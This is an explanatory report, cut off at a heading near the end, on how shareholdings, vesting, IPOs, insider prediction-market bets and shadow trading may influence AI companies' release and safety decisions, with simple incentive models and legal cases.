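# How bets, share prices and investor expectations bear on AI safety decisions

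## How a financial stake can reach a safety decision

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. People inside these companies choose how long to test a model, whether to keep training it, when to release it and which uses to block. A choice of this kind is a safety decision if it changes the risk the model poses. Many of the people who make these decisions, and far more who only watch them, have a financial stake in the result. A financial stake is anything that makes a person richer or poorer depending on what an AI company does, such as shares, options, funding terms that release money at a milestone, or a bet on a model's release date.

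People disagree about what these stakes do. A stake might push a company to release a model early or to hold it back. It might also lead the company to relabel the model, changing its name, release status or risk rating in a way that changes what somebody owes or receives. It is usually easy to establish that a stake existed, and harder to establish whether its holder could affect the decision. It is often very hard to tell from outside whether the stake did affect the decision, because the person with money at risk usually had other reasons to act the same way.

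### Who decides

The public launch comes late in a series of choices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of its practices, treats research, internal deployment (the company's own staff using a model) and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. Someone who has bet on a launch date cares about external deployment, while an investor who wants the company to stay ahead technically may care more about research.

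Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic issued the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a course of action. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without them. OpenAI's board may reverse the decision. These arrangements may have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

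At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. In a signed commentary, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) calls these safeguards substantive but asks whether they would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Sharma would have the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves any launch, so that the company does not first learn during a dispute that it cannot afford to wait.

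### Shares, vesting, sales and bets

A share is part of the ownership of a company. Its holder gains when the company becomes more valuable and can lose no more than the share is worth. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price the company sets now. An option holder profits if the share price rises above the set price and doesn't have to buy if it falls below. That can make a gamble attractive to someone who would refuse it as an ordinary shareholder. Thairath Online lists options among the ways Anthropic pays its staff, along with restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later.

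Vesting is the schedule on which shares promised to an employee become theirs, often over about four years. An employee who leaves early gives up the shares that haven't vested. Even vested shares are hard to sell while the company is private, because there is no open market in them. Staff may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised opportunity to sell shares to investors, or for an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public. For an IPO in the United States, the company files a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form contains the prospectus, a legally binding document that describes the company and its risks to buyers. A company can submit a confidential draft first, as Anthropic did months before it listed in November 2026. Good or bad news matters more than usual to the people selling around the date of a tender offer or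 IPO.

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts, which usually pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The price of a contract therefore roughly matches the probability traders give the event. If a contract on a model's release by 31 March trades at 20 cents, traders think the chance is about 20%, and a person who spends $2,000 on 10,000 contracts will receive $10,000 if the model is released in time. Settlement is the ruling, under the contract's written terms, on whether the event happened and who gets the money. A limited preview for selected customers might count as a release, depending on those terms. The buyer may be a stranger to the company or an insider, someone with non-public information about it. Insider betting has occurred at OpenAI.

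### Owning and controlling

A large shareholder, like an insider, may have no power over a company's decisions. When Anthropic listed, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The seven co-founders together held 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026), but a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The trust, rather than either group, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so on paper people with no shares choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and both groups own shares.

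A partner without voting rights can still have leverage. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models, and sales through the big cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Both companies also sell their own models. If Anthropic delays a release, Google's 13.4% stake may lose value while Google's own model, Gemini, gains customers, so the size of the stake alone is a poor guide to what Google would want.

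### A simple model

Suppose a company has a finished model and can release it now or wait for more testing. Releasing now gains the company an amount B, compared with waiting. It also adds a probability p of an accident that would cost the company L, in damages, lost customers and lost reputation, and cost everyone else H. On average the company gains from releasing if

B − pL > 0

and society as a whole gains if

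B − p(L + H) > 0.

The two differ by pH, the expected harm to outsiders. (Benefits to users are missing here. Adding them would make release look better for society.)

As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model earns the company $2 billion (B), the chance of an accident is 1% (p), and an accident would cost the company $50 billion (L) and everyone else $500 billion (H). OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent accidents of this size, since OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's expected loss from an accident is $0.5 billion, so it gains $1.5 billion from release. Society's expected loss is $5.5 billion, so release costs society $3.5 billion. The company would release the model at any accident risk below 4%, but society would want it to do so only below about 0.36%.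 Between those limits, even a careful and well-informed company would release a model that society would want it to hold.

Now take one person who owns a fraction s of the company and has a bet that pays b if the release happens. That person gains from release if

s(B − pL) + b > 0.

The price of the bet does not affect which outcome a person prefers, because the money is gone either way. Without a bet, the size of their shareholding, s, doesn't affect that preference either. A founder and a junior engineer who both hold plain shares both want whatever raises the company's value, though the founder wants it more. A shareholder who also holds a bet may not want the company's value to rise.

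If B falls to $0.3 billion and nothing else changes, releasing now costs the company $0.2 billion on average and society $5.2 billion. An employee who owns a millionth of the company loses $200 on shares, but comes out $9,800 ahead after winning a $10,000 bet on release. A founder who owns 2% loses $4 million, so the same bet is trivial. The founder's stake would still be far larger than the bet after giving most of it away. Anthropic's co-founders, who own about 1.8% each, have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

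With a $10,000 bet, anyone who owns less than 1/20,000 of the company comes out ahead from a release that harms it. In a company worth $1 trillion, that share is $50 million of stock, and nearly all the staff own less. Almost none of them can order a release, but some run tests, write up results or fix the faults that hold a launch back, and a small influence from one of them may be enough when the decision is close.

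The formula applies only to holders who keep their shares long enough to bear the loss. In the second example, release brings the employee a sure $300 and an expected accident loss of $500. If the employee can sell in a tender offer after the launch but before any accident, and the buyers have not lowered the price to reflect the risk, the employee keeps the $300 and the buyers take on the expected $500 loss. The employee then favours release even without a bet. Vesting has the opposite effect on people whose shares won't vest for years, because they cannot sell before the consequences arrive.

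### Three rival hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that financial stakes speed up release. Shareholders gain from a launch soon, while much of the harm from an accident comes later and falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general argument that private companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If the hypothesis is right, releases should cluster just before dates on which money depends, such as a funding deadline or a share sale, with testing shortened to meet them.

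Under the second hypothesis, financial stakes discipline companies because L is large and shareholders know it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is a theoretical study of one company that supplies a model to several competing businesses, all of which bear costs when the model causes an accident. In this setting, profit alone can lead both the supplier and its customers to spend on safety. How much they spend depends strongly on the competition between them, and a legal minimum raises it. The result is less informative about H because it concerns accidents whose costs fall on the firms themselves.

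In the first numerical example, the company would hold the model back only if L rose above $200 billion, which means bearing more than a third of the total damage instead of about a tenth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might do, but it identifies a problem with proof. When many AI systems interact and something goes wrong, a court may be unable to determine whose model caused the harm, and the developers are then unlikely to pay. Reputational damage doesn't depend on meeting a court's standard of proof, and may discipline developers more than liability does.

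According to the third hypothesis, financial stakes add little to what competition and mission would produce anyway. If $1.7 billion of the $2 billion in B comes from customers who would go to a rival during the delay, then without the rival B falls to $0.3 billion and the company prefers to wait. Competition therefore reverses the decision, which no change in who owns the shares could do.

OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors' behavior into account in their safety rules. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without one, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore does not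 promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, whereas its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready. This reasoning may well be sincere and correct, but it is also the reasoning that would best suit a shareholder who wants to move quickly, so the text of a policy is not enough to establish whether it came from concern for safety or from financial pressure.

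A developer's mission is also hard to interpret, because the same convictions can support a launch or a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing development, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) says he joined the field hoping to speed up medical progress, then argues that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

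*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable, over the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three. The period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

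Two forces account for the gap in Gan's model. Labs compete for the prize, and each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. How much each force explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, competition explains 65% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe if full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

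These figures depend on an assumption, because Gan does not observe how strongly competition motivates real labs. The paper assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and sets the competitive incentive at whatever strength makes that choice worthwhile. If real labs hurry partly because their founders believe in the mission, or because staff are waiting for a share sale, the model's competitive incentive includes that haste too. The prize is also money, so a lab whose owners had nothing to gain from commercial leadership would have less reason to race for it. The first and third hypotheses therefore overlap more than their advocates tend to acknowledge. A stake that varies while the competition stays the same can separate them, such as a payment that falls due on one date rather than another.

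### Questions to put to each case

Five questions help sort real cases. Their order matters because a case that fails the second or third question is of little use in answering the last two.

1. What was at stake? The answer should include an amount, a direction (does the holder gain from release or from delay?) and a date, if there is one. "The company wanted to make money" is too vague to test.

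2. Who held it? A company, its chief executive, its engineers and its cloud supplier can have different interests in the same launch, and one holder may have two stakes that pull against each other.

3. What power did the holder have? This covers formal authority, such as a vote or a signature, and informal influence through test results, chip supply or a threat to resign. A person who merely knew the release date could profit from it without moving it by an hour.

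4. What did the company decide, and did it change the risk? Moving a launch by a day to suit the news cycle is a decision about timing. It becomes a safety decision if the company cuts testing to make the date, or uses the extra time to fix something.

5. What else could explain the decision? A rival's launch in the same week, a technical fault, a regulator's request or a sincere change of view may each be sufficient. The most useful evidence is a comparison: what the same company did when the money was absent, or what a competitor without the stake did under the same pressure. Documents and testimony from the time come next. A stake and a decision that merely point in the same direction are weak evidence, since at a fast-growing company almost everyone owns shares and almost every month brings a release.

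## Insider bets on AI release dates

A bet on a release date is an unusually well-defined financial stake because the contract names an event, a deadline and a payment. There is little doubt about which result the holder wants. Identifying the holder is much harder, because many bettors trade under pseudonyms, and so is finding out whether that person has any say over the launch.

### What counts as a release

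The two best-known prediction markets in the United States are Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, and Polymarket, which is based in New York but whose main platform is closed to Americans. Contracts on AI products have become common on both, according to The Information. Traders usually bet on whether a named company will release a named model by a given date, often with several deadlines to choose from. If a contract on release by the end of March costs 20 cents and one on release by the end of April costs 50 cents, traders put the chance of an April release at about 30%.

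Polymarket's bets on AI release dates usually pay "yes" only if the general public has access to the model by the deadline. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone can join counts, but a private trial for selected customers does not. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months, or supply it to a few large customers, without triggering a payout to people who bet "yes". The main evidence of a release is the company's own announcement, with credible news reports as the fallback.

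The sums in the reported cases are modest for the AI industry, from a few thousand dollars to about $300,000 for a cluster of accounts. This is partly because these markets are thin. Someone who tries to buy $1 million of a contract at 20 cents will run out of sellers at that price, push the price up and draw attention.

### The evidence of insider betting

In the week before 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information found, from trades displayed on the accounts' pages, that four of them made over $13,000 in total. The bets may have come from inside the company, but an outsider could also have made them, because Tom Warren of The Verge had reported on 5 December that OpenAI was planning to launch GPT-5.2 the following week.

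Much better evidence came from OpenAI itself. Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Wired broke the story in February, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes its report at length. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. But it had investigated, and it had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing breach, so the dismissal is good evidence that at least one insider used confidential information in this way. It doesn't show that the employee could influence a launch, since nobody outside the company knows the employee's job or which contracts were involved.

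Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, of bets on OpenAI going back to March 2023. Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that lists each wallet (the address from which someone trades) but not its owner. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as a new wallet, little or no trading history and a significant stake. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. The bets were on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

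In the 40 hours before the browser launch, 13 wallets that had never traded staked a combined $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $23,800 each. Matt Saincome, who runs Unusual Whales, told Wired that so many new wallets making the same bet at the same time raises "a real question about whether the secret is getting out".

A winning bet from a new wallet raises the question of insider trading but doesn't prove it. In an invented example, 2,000 new wallets each place one bet on an OpenAI launch. Insiders own 20 of them and always win. Outsiders own the other 1,980, and a tenth of them guess right. A search for new wallets that won would find 218, of which 198, or 91%, would belong to outsiders who were lucky. Limiting the search to large bets should raise the share of insiders, if insiders bet more than other people do. A fair test would also count the new wallets that bet large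 sums on the wrong date.

Clustering is harder to explain by luck, because lucky outsiders have no reason to bet at around the same time unless they have all seen the same clue, such as a teaser on social media or an unfamiliar product name in an app's code. One person could also have opened all 13 wallets to disguise a single large bet, or one insider could have told a dozen friends.

The flagged bet on Altman shows how public news can make it hard to tell whether a bettor had inside information. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, a new wallet bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again. That pattern looks suspicious, but news outlets were already reporting talks about bringing him back, so anyone following the news might have made the same bet.

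The search would probably also miss an insider who trades through an old account with a long record of football bets, so the true number of insider wallets could be higher or lower than 60. The flags alone don't support Saincome's broader claim to Wired that insider trading by tech workers is "happening all over the place". The OpenAI dismissal makes that claim more believable, but it doesn't confirm that any particular wallet belonged to an insider.

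### The charges against a Google engineer

The largest known case at an AI developer involved bets on search rankings, not on a model. On 27 May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a complaint against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. They accuse him of using confidential data to bet on Google's "Year in Search", its annual list of popular searches, before the company published it. One of the alleged winning bets was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025.

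The account, AlphaRaccoon, risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million in profit, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026), from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors say Spagnuolo found the data with an internal tool that carried a "Google Confidential" banner. According to ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google engineer for allegedly using insider info*, Google said all employees could use the tool but that betting on such information was "a serious breach of our policies". If Google is right about the tool, many other employees could have placed the same bets.

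Spagnuolo faces one count each of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. On 2 September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the bets were not financial instruments covered by US commodities law, that US law does not reach a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) sets out these arguments in a quotation from Wired. No news of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026, and the charges remain allegations.

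The case is relevant to AI releases mainly because it suggests that one person with early access to a company's information can put millions of dollars into bets about that company within two months, at least when the contracts are popular enough.

### Knowing a date and moving it

None of these cases shows anyone moving an AI release date to win a bet. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, its employee only used information. Prosecutors accuse Spagnuolo of reading the search rankings early, not of altering them. The owners of the flagged wallets are unknown, so it is unclear whether they could influence the events they bet on.

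The timing of the browser bets hints that the bettors had learned the launch date and were not trying to change it. Someone who planned to bring a launch forward would do best to buy early, while the contract was cheap. The 13 wallets bought within 40 hours of the launch, when OpenAI had presumably settled the date and finished most of the preparation. It is still possible that a bettor had some control over the date and waited until the outcome was nearly certain.

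Regulators have already dealt with this distinction outside AI. Law360's *CFTC Fines George Santos Over Prediction Market Trades* reported that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US commodities and derivatives markets, ordered the former congressman to pay $35,000 over bets about his own attendance at the president's State of the Union speech in 2026. Santos could decide that outcome alone, which almost nobody at an AI company could do for a model launch.

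The size of the bets also limits whose decisions they could plausibly influence. If one person controlled all 13 browser wallets, the bets paid that person at least $309,486. In the earlier example of a release that costs the company $0.2 billion, that sum would exceed the loss for anyone who owns less than about 1/650 of the company. That includes nearly every employee, but not a founder with 1% or 2%.

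A bettor who knows only the release date may still affect safety indirectly. If a contract jumps from 30 to 90 cents overnight, rivals can see it, and one might bring its own launch forward. A company that fears leaks may tell fewer staff about its plans. If the people left out include those who test the model for dangerous abilities, they will have less time to prepare. No one has documented either effect at an AI company, and both would be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition and secrecy.

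### Whether insiders make prices more informative

Some economists and market operators think insiders should be welcome to trade. Henry Manne made the classic case in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), arguing that when informed people trade, they move the price closer to the shares' true value, and everyone else can see the new price. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, made a similar argument for prediction markets when he told Axios that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* collects this and similar remarks.

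Insider bets can reveal a launch before it is announced. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a model is released by Friday trades at 20 cents, and an engineer knows that the launch is on Thursday. The engineer profits on every contract bought below $1, and so keeps buying until sellers run out or the price approaches $1. Outsiders who see the price rise learn that a launch is likely, which might help a customer decide whether to sign a year-long deal for the old model.

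The standard reply is that insiders take their profits from the other traders, who may stop trading. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed how this works in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders*. In a simple version, a contract has an even chance of paying $1. A fraction *a* of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. A dealer who expects to break even must treat each purchase as evidence that the event will happen and each sale as evidence that it won't. The dealer therefore sets

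selling price = (1 + a)/2

buying price = (1 − a)/2.

The gap between the two prices equals *a*. With no insiders, the dealer buys and sells at 50 cents. If one trader in ten is an insider, the dealer sells at 55 cents and buys at 45, and at four in ten the prices are 70 and 30. Ordinary traders pay for the difference. As they leave, the insiders' share grows and the gap widens again, until there may be too little trading for the price to be informative. Insiders could make a market very accurate for the last two days but less accurate for the preceding three months, when a forecast would have been more useful.

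A second reply is that outsiders can learn little about safety from the price of a release-date contract. They would like to know whether a model failed a test or whether the company cut its testing short, but the contract pays out only on the release date. Its price may fall because testers found something dangerous or because the payment page is broken, and an outsider cannot tell which.

A company can also collect what its employees know without a public market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company, where staff traded on questions such as sales and whether projects would finish on time. The markets were more accurate than the companies' expert forecasts, with an average squared error as much as 25% lower. Google's staff played for small prizes. This suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit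 Coplan describes at little cost, although the public does not share in it.

The exchanges have been moving away from openly welcoming insider trading. When Kalshi announced action against two users in February 2026, it said that "as a regulated exchange, we ban insider trading". Gizmodo suggests a commercial motive, since prediction markets want corporate partners and corporations dislike people trading on their secrets.

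### Shadow trading

An insider who wants to bet more than a thinly traded contract can absorb could use the much larger stock market. Shadow trading means using confidential information about one company to trade the shares of another that the news will affect. Mehta, Reeb and Zhao (2021) named the practice in *Shadow Trading*, which found signs of informed trading in the shares of companies' business partners and competitors before the companies released important news.

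The leading legal case is *SEC v. Panuwat*. In August 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. Within minutes he bought call options, which gain value when a share price rises, in Incyte, a similar drug company that had no part in the deal. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when news of the deal came out, and Panuwat made about $107,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, sued him. A jury found him liable in 2024, and the judge imposed a penalty of three times the profit. Panuwat appealed.

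The SEC's case against Panuwat relied heavily on Medivation's insider-trading policy, which forbade staff to use confidential information to trade the securities of other public companies, including competitors. The SEC could therefore argue that he had broken a duty to his employer. Prosecutors would have a weaker argument against an employee of an AI company whose policy mentions only its own shares, though they could still rely on more general duties of confidentiality.

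AI launches can move other companies' shares far more than 8%. In early February 2026, after Anthropic released add-ons for its Claude assistant, including one for legal work, shares of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell by more than a tenth in a day. Shares of other companies that sell software and professional data also fell. Someone at Anthropic who knew about the release could have bought put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Nobody appears to have accused an AI company's employee of doing this.

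Shadow trading is a less certain bet than a release-date contract. An insider may know when a product will launch but not how investors will react, and most AI launches barely move other companies' shares. Shadow trading matters for safety decisions because the positions can be much bigger. A senior executive with a say over launches could make millions from options on a large software company, in an account with no visible connection to the AI company. An insider who has bought shares in a business that the new model threatens could also profit from a delay.

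### The rules and their gaps

US commodities law generally lets people trade on information the other side lacks. A farmer, for example, may trade wheat futures knowing that the harvest looks poor. The Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibit fraud, which includes using confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. That covers an employee who secretly bets on the employer's launch date. It is much less likely to cover an AI company that bets on its own plans, or an employee who bets with the company's permission, because neither breaches such a duty.

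Even this protection depends on how the courts classify event contracts. The fraud rules cover these contracts if they are "swaps", a category that includes contracts paying on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Lawyers at Debevoise write in Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* that federal enforcement power depends on that question. Spagnuolo's lawyers say that a broad reading of the definition would make a charity raffle a financial instrument.

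The first jury to consider the matter is hearing the case of Gannon Van Dyke, an American soldier accused of using secret plans for the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro to win more than $400,000 on Polymarket. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. The trial opened on 8 December, according to ABC News's *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro's capture* (2026). The judge refused to dismiss the case and left for trial the question of whether the contracts were swaps, which could settle three of the five charges, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). Prosecutors call the contracts "inherently economic" and say they are swaps even under a test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court (Tupikova, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026).

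A contract on a major AI release should fit the definition of "swap" more easily than one on the most-searched singer, because such releases have moved companies' market value by billions of dollars. But a court that read the definition narrowly enough could exclude both.

Wire fraud is a separate charge that does not require a swap, but the defendant must have taken property. A secret may not count as property if it has no commercial value to its owner. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers New York overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former manager at the digital-art marketplace OpenSea, because the judge had told the jury that it could convict without finding such value. Spagnuolo's third argument relies on that decision. That argument would be harder to make about a frontier model's launch date, because rivals would want to know the date when planning their own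 launches.

US law may also not reach trades made abroad. Spagnuolo was in Zurich, and a company based in Panama formally runs Polymarket's main platform. In Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, lawyers at Akin expect the case to help clarify how far US agencies can police foreign trading. If the defence wins on this point, AI staff in London or Zurich could have less to fear from US commodities law than colleagues in San Francisco.

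The exchanges enforce their own rules. Kalshi checks its customers' identities, so it can match a trader to an employer. One of the two users it acted against in February was a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, who had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success. The editor was then fired, as Pollard (2026) reported in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*. Polymarket tightened its written rules in March to bar trading on stolen confidential information. It says it reported Van Dyke's trades to the authorities, and it promised more internal monitoring after the arrest, according to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). An exchange can fine or ban a customer, but it will struggle to spot an insider who passes the tip to a friend. It also sees only the trades on its own platform, so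 it would miss an insider who bets there and buys stock options elsewhere.

Bills in Congress have concentrated on public officials. A bill Representative Ritchie Torres introduced in January 2026 would bar elected officials, political appointees and federal employees from betting on government actions and political outcomes when they hold inside information. It would not apply to staff at OpenAI or Google. It also might not apply to a government scientist who tests a model before launch and bets on the date, because a private company's release is not a government action. Existing commodities law already restricts what federal employees may do with information from their jobs, but whether those provisions cover such bets again depends on what counts as a swap.

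For now, the most direct restraint on insider betting by AI company staff is the threat of dismissal. OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets", and The Information found in December 2025 that more companies were extending their share-trading policies to cover such bets. An employer can act without proving that a contract is a swap, and a dismissed employee may lose unvested shares worth far more than the winnings. But the company must first find out who placed the bet, and it cannot dismiss people who do not work for it. Cloud suppliers, journalists briefed before a launch and outside safety testers may also know the release date, so the developer would have to forbid such bets in its agreements with them.

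## Bettors who can change the result they bet on

An insider who knows a launch date can win a bet without affecting the launch, but some bettors can also influence the result or the evidence for it. Bettors can manipulate a market in three ways. Price manipulation means trading to push a contract's price up or down, usually to mislead people who read it as a forecast. Settlement manipulation means interfering with the evidence that decides who gets paid, such as a news report or a reading from a website. Outcome manipulation means changing the event itself.

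Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases a model by 31 March. A trader could manipulate the price by buying heavily so that rivals think a launch is near. A trader could manipulate the settlement by persuading a reporter to describe a private trial as a public release. An engineer who has bet on "yes" could manipulate the outcome by keeping quiet about a fault that would delay the launch. Of the three, only the engineer would directly make the model more dangerous.

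### Staff who bet on their own project

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled employees who bet on whether their company will finish a project by a deadline. Each employee starts with a personal estimate of the chance of success and updates it from the market price, which in this model reveals everything the others know. Optimists bet on success and pessimists bet against it. Each can also act to make success more or less likely, at a cost that climbs more and more steeply. With two employees,

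ln(π/(1 − π)) = a + m₁ + m₂

where π is the chance of success as one of them sees it, a combines that person's starting estimate with the shared information, and m₁ and m₂ are the two employees' efforts to help (positive) or hinder (negative) the project.

Anyone who has bet on success chooses a positive m, and anyone who has bet against it chooses a negative one. Their efforts partly cancel, which wastes some of the work. They rarely cancel completely, because the same effort changes a probability most when it is near 50%. An m of 0.2 raises a 50% chance to 55%, but a 10% chance only to 12%. The bettor whose estimate is nearer 50% therefore has more to gain and pushes harder. This is the optimist when the project looks unlikely to succeed, and the pessimist when it looks likely to. With two equally cautious employees, betting therefore helps a project that is running late and harms one that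 is on track, though never by enough to move the price across 50 cents.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) examines whether a price remains informative when the traders decide the result. It models a game with two stages and two players, Alice and Bob. Each player starts with a private signal, which in a product launch might be whether they can finish their share of the work on time.

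In the first stage, they trade a contract that starts at 50 cents. Alice trades first. Bob may then trade or stay out, and Alice knows only how likely he is to trade. In the second stage, each casts a vote of 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. A vote stands for whatever a person does to help or hinder the result. If Bob has not traded, he votes according to his signal. Anyone who has traded casts whichever vote pays them more.

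An automated dealer rewards traders for moving the price closer to the final payout, v. Under one common rule, a trader who moves the price from p to r receives (v − p)² − (v − r)².

1. If Alice raises the price to r, she profits from a high payout, so she votes 1 whatever her signal.

2. If Bob trades, he can see from the price how Alice will vote. He can vote 1 as well and move the price to $1, which earns him (1 − r)². Or he can vote 0, which fixes the payout at 50 cents, and move the price back there, which earns him (r − 0.5)². Voting 1 pays better as long as r is below 0.75.

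3. Alice therefore stops at 75 cents, the highest price at which Bob will still join her. Both vote 1 and the contract pays $1. Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob 0.0625, so she takes three quarters of the profit. They don't need to speak to each other, and Bob's signal has no effect on the result.

If Bob probably won't trade, Alice does better by predicting his honest vote and setting the price at the payout she expects. Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a fuller version of the analysis, shows how small the chance that he trades must be. If Alice thinks Bob's signal is 75% likely to be a 1, she prices honestly under this rule only if that chance is below about 4.6%. Under a logarithmic rule, the limit is about 17% in an example where she can barely guess his signal, and 4% in one where she is 82% sure of it.

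Even below these limits, where the price reflects what bettors believe, Alice still votes for the side she has bet on, so the result may differ from what it would have been without a market. An accurate forecast of a launch therefore doesn't prove that betting had no effect on the launch.

Most people who work on a real launch do not bet on it, which dilutes the influence of those who do, but a single bettor can still often delay the launch by not finishing a task. One person can rarely speed up a launch alone, so someone who bets against an on-time launch usually has more power over the result than someone who bets on one. Safety testers are an exception, because they can help a launch go ahead on time by not reporting a problem.

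### How long a false price lasts

Economists have often argued that attempts to manipulate prices fail because other traders profit by pushing the price back. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), using 817 markets on Manifold, a site where traders could donate their winnings to charity. In each market they chose at random whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points by betting on "yes", lower it by 5 by betting on "no", or place no bet. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

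Other traders undid part of the change, quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders, more activity or a duplicate on another site. A follow-up experiment with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effect of their bets lasted partly because the bets were small enough that the resulting prices were still believable. In an earlier experiment at racetracks, Colin Camerer placed large bets and cancelled them before the race, and their effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

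Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market in which one large, biased bettor temporarily shifted the price. The shift was bigger when that bettor held a larger share of the market's money, and it lasted longer when other traders copied the price or were slow to learn.

A false price affects a safety decision only if someone with power over the decision believes it. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues study traders who accept a loss in a market to influence a decision that depends on its price. A supplier who wanted an AI company to hurry, for example, could buy contracts on a rival's launch to make the launch look more likely. This would be cheap in a thin market, but the company would probably have better information about its rival than a betting price, and no one has reported such a case.

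### Changing the evidence

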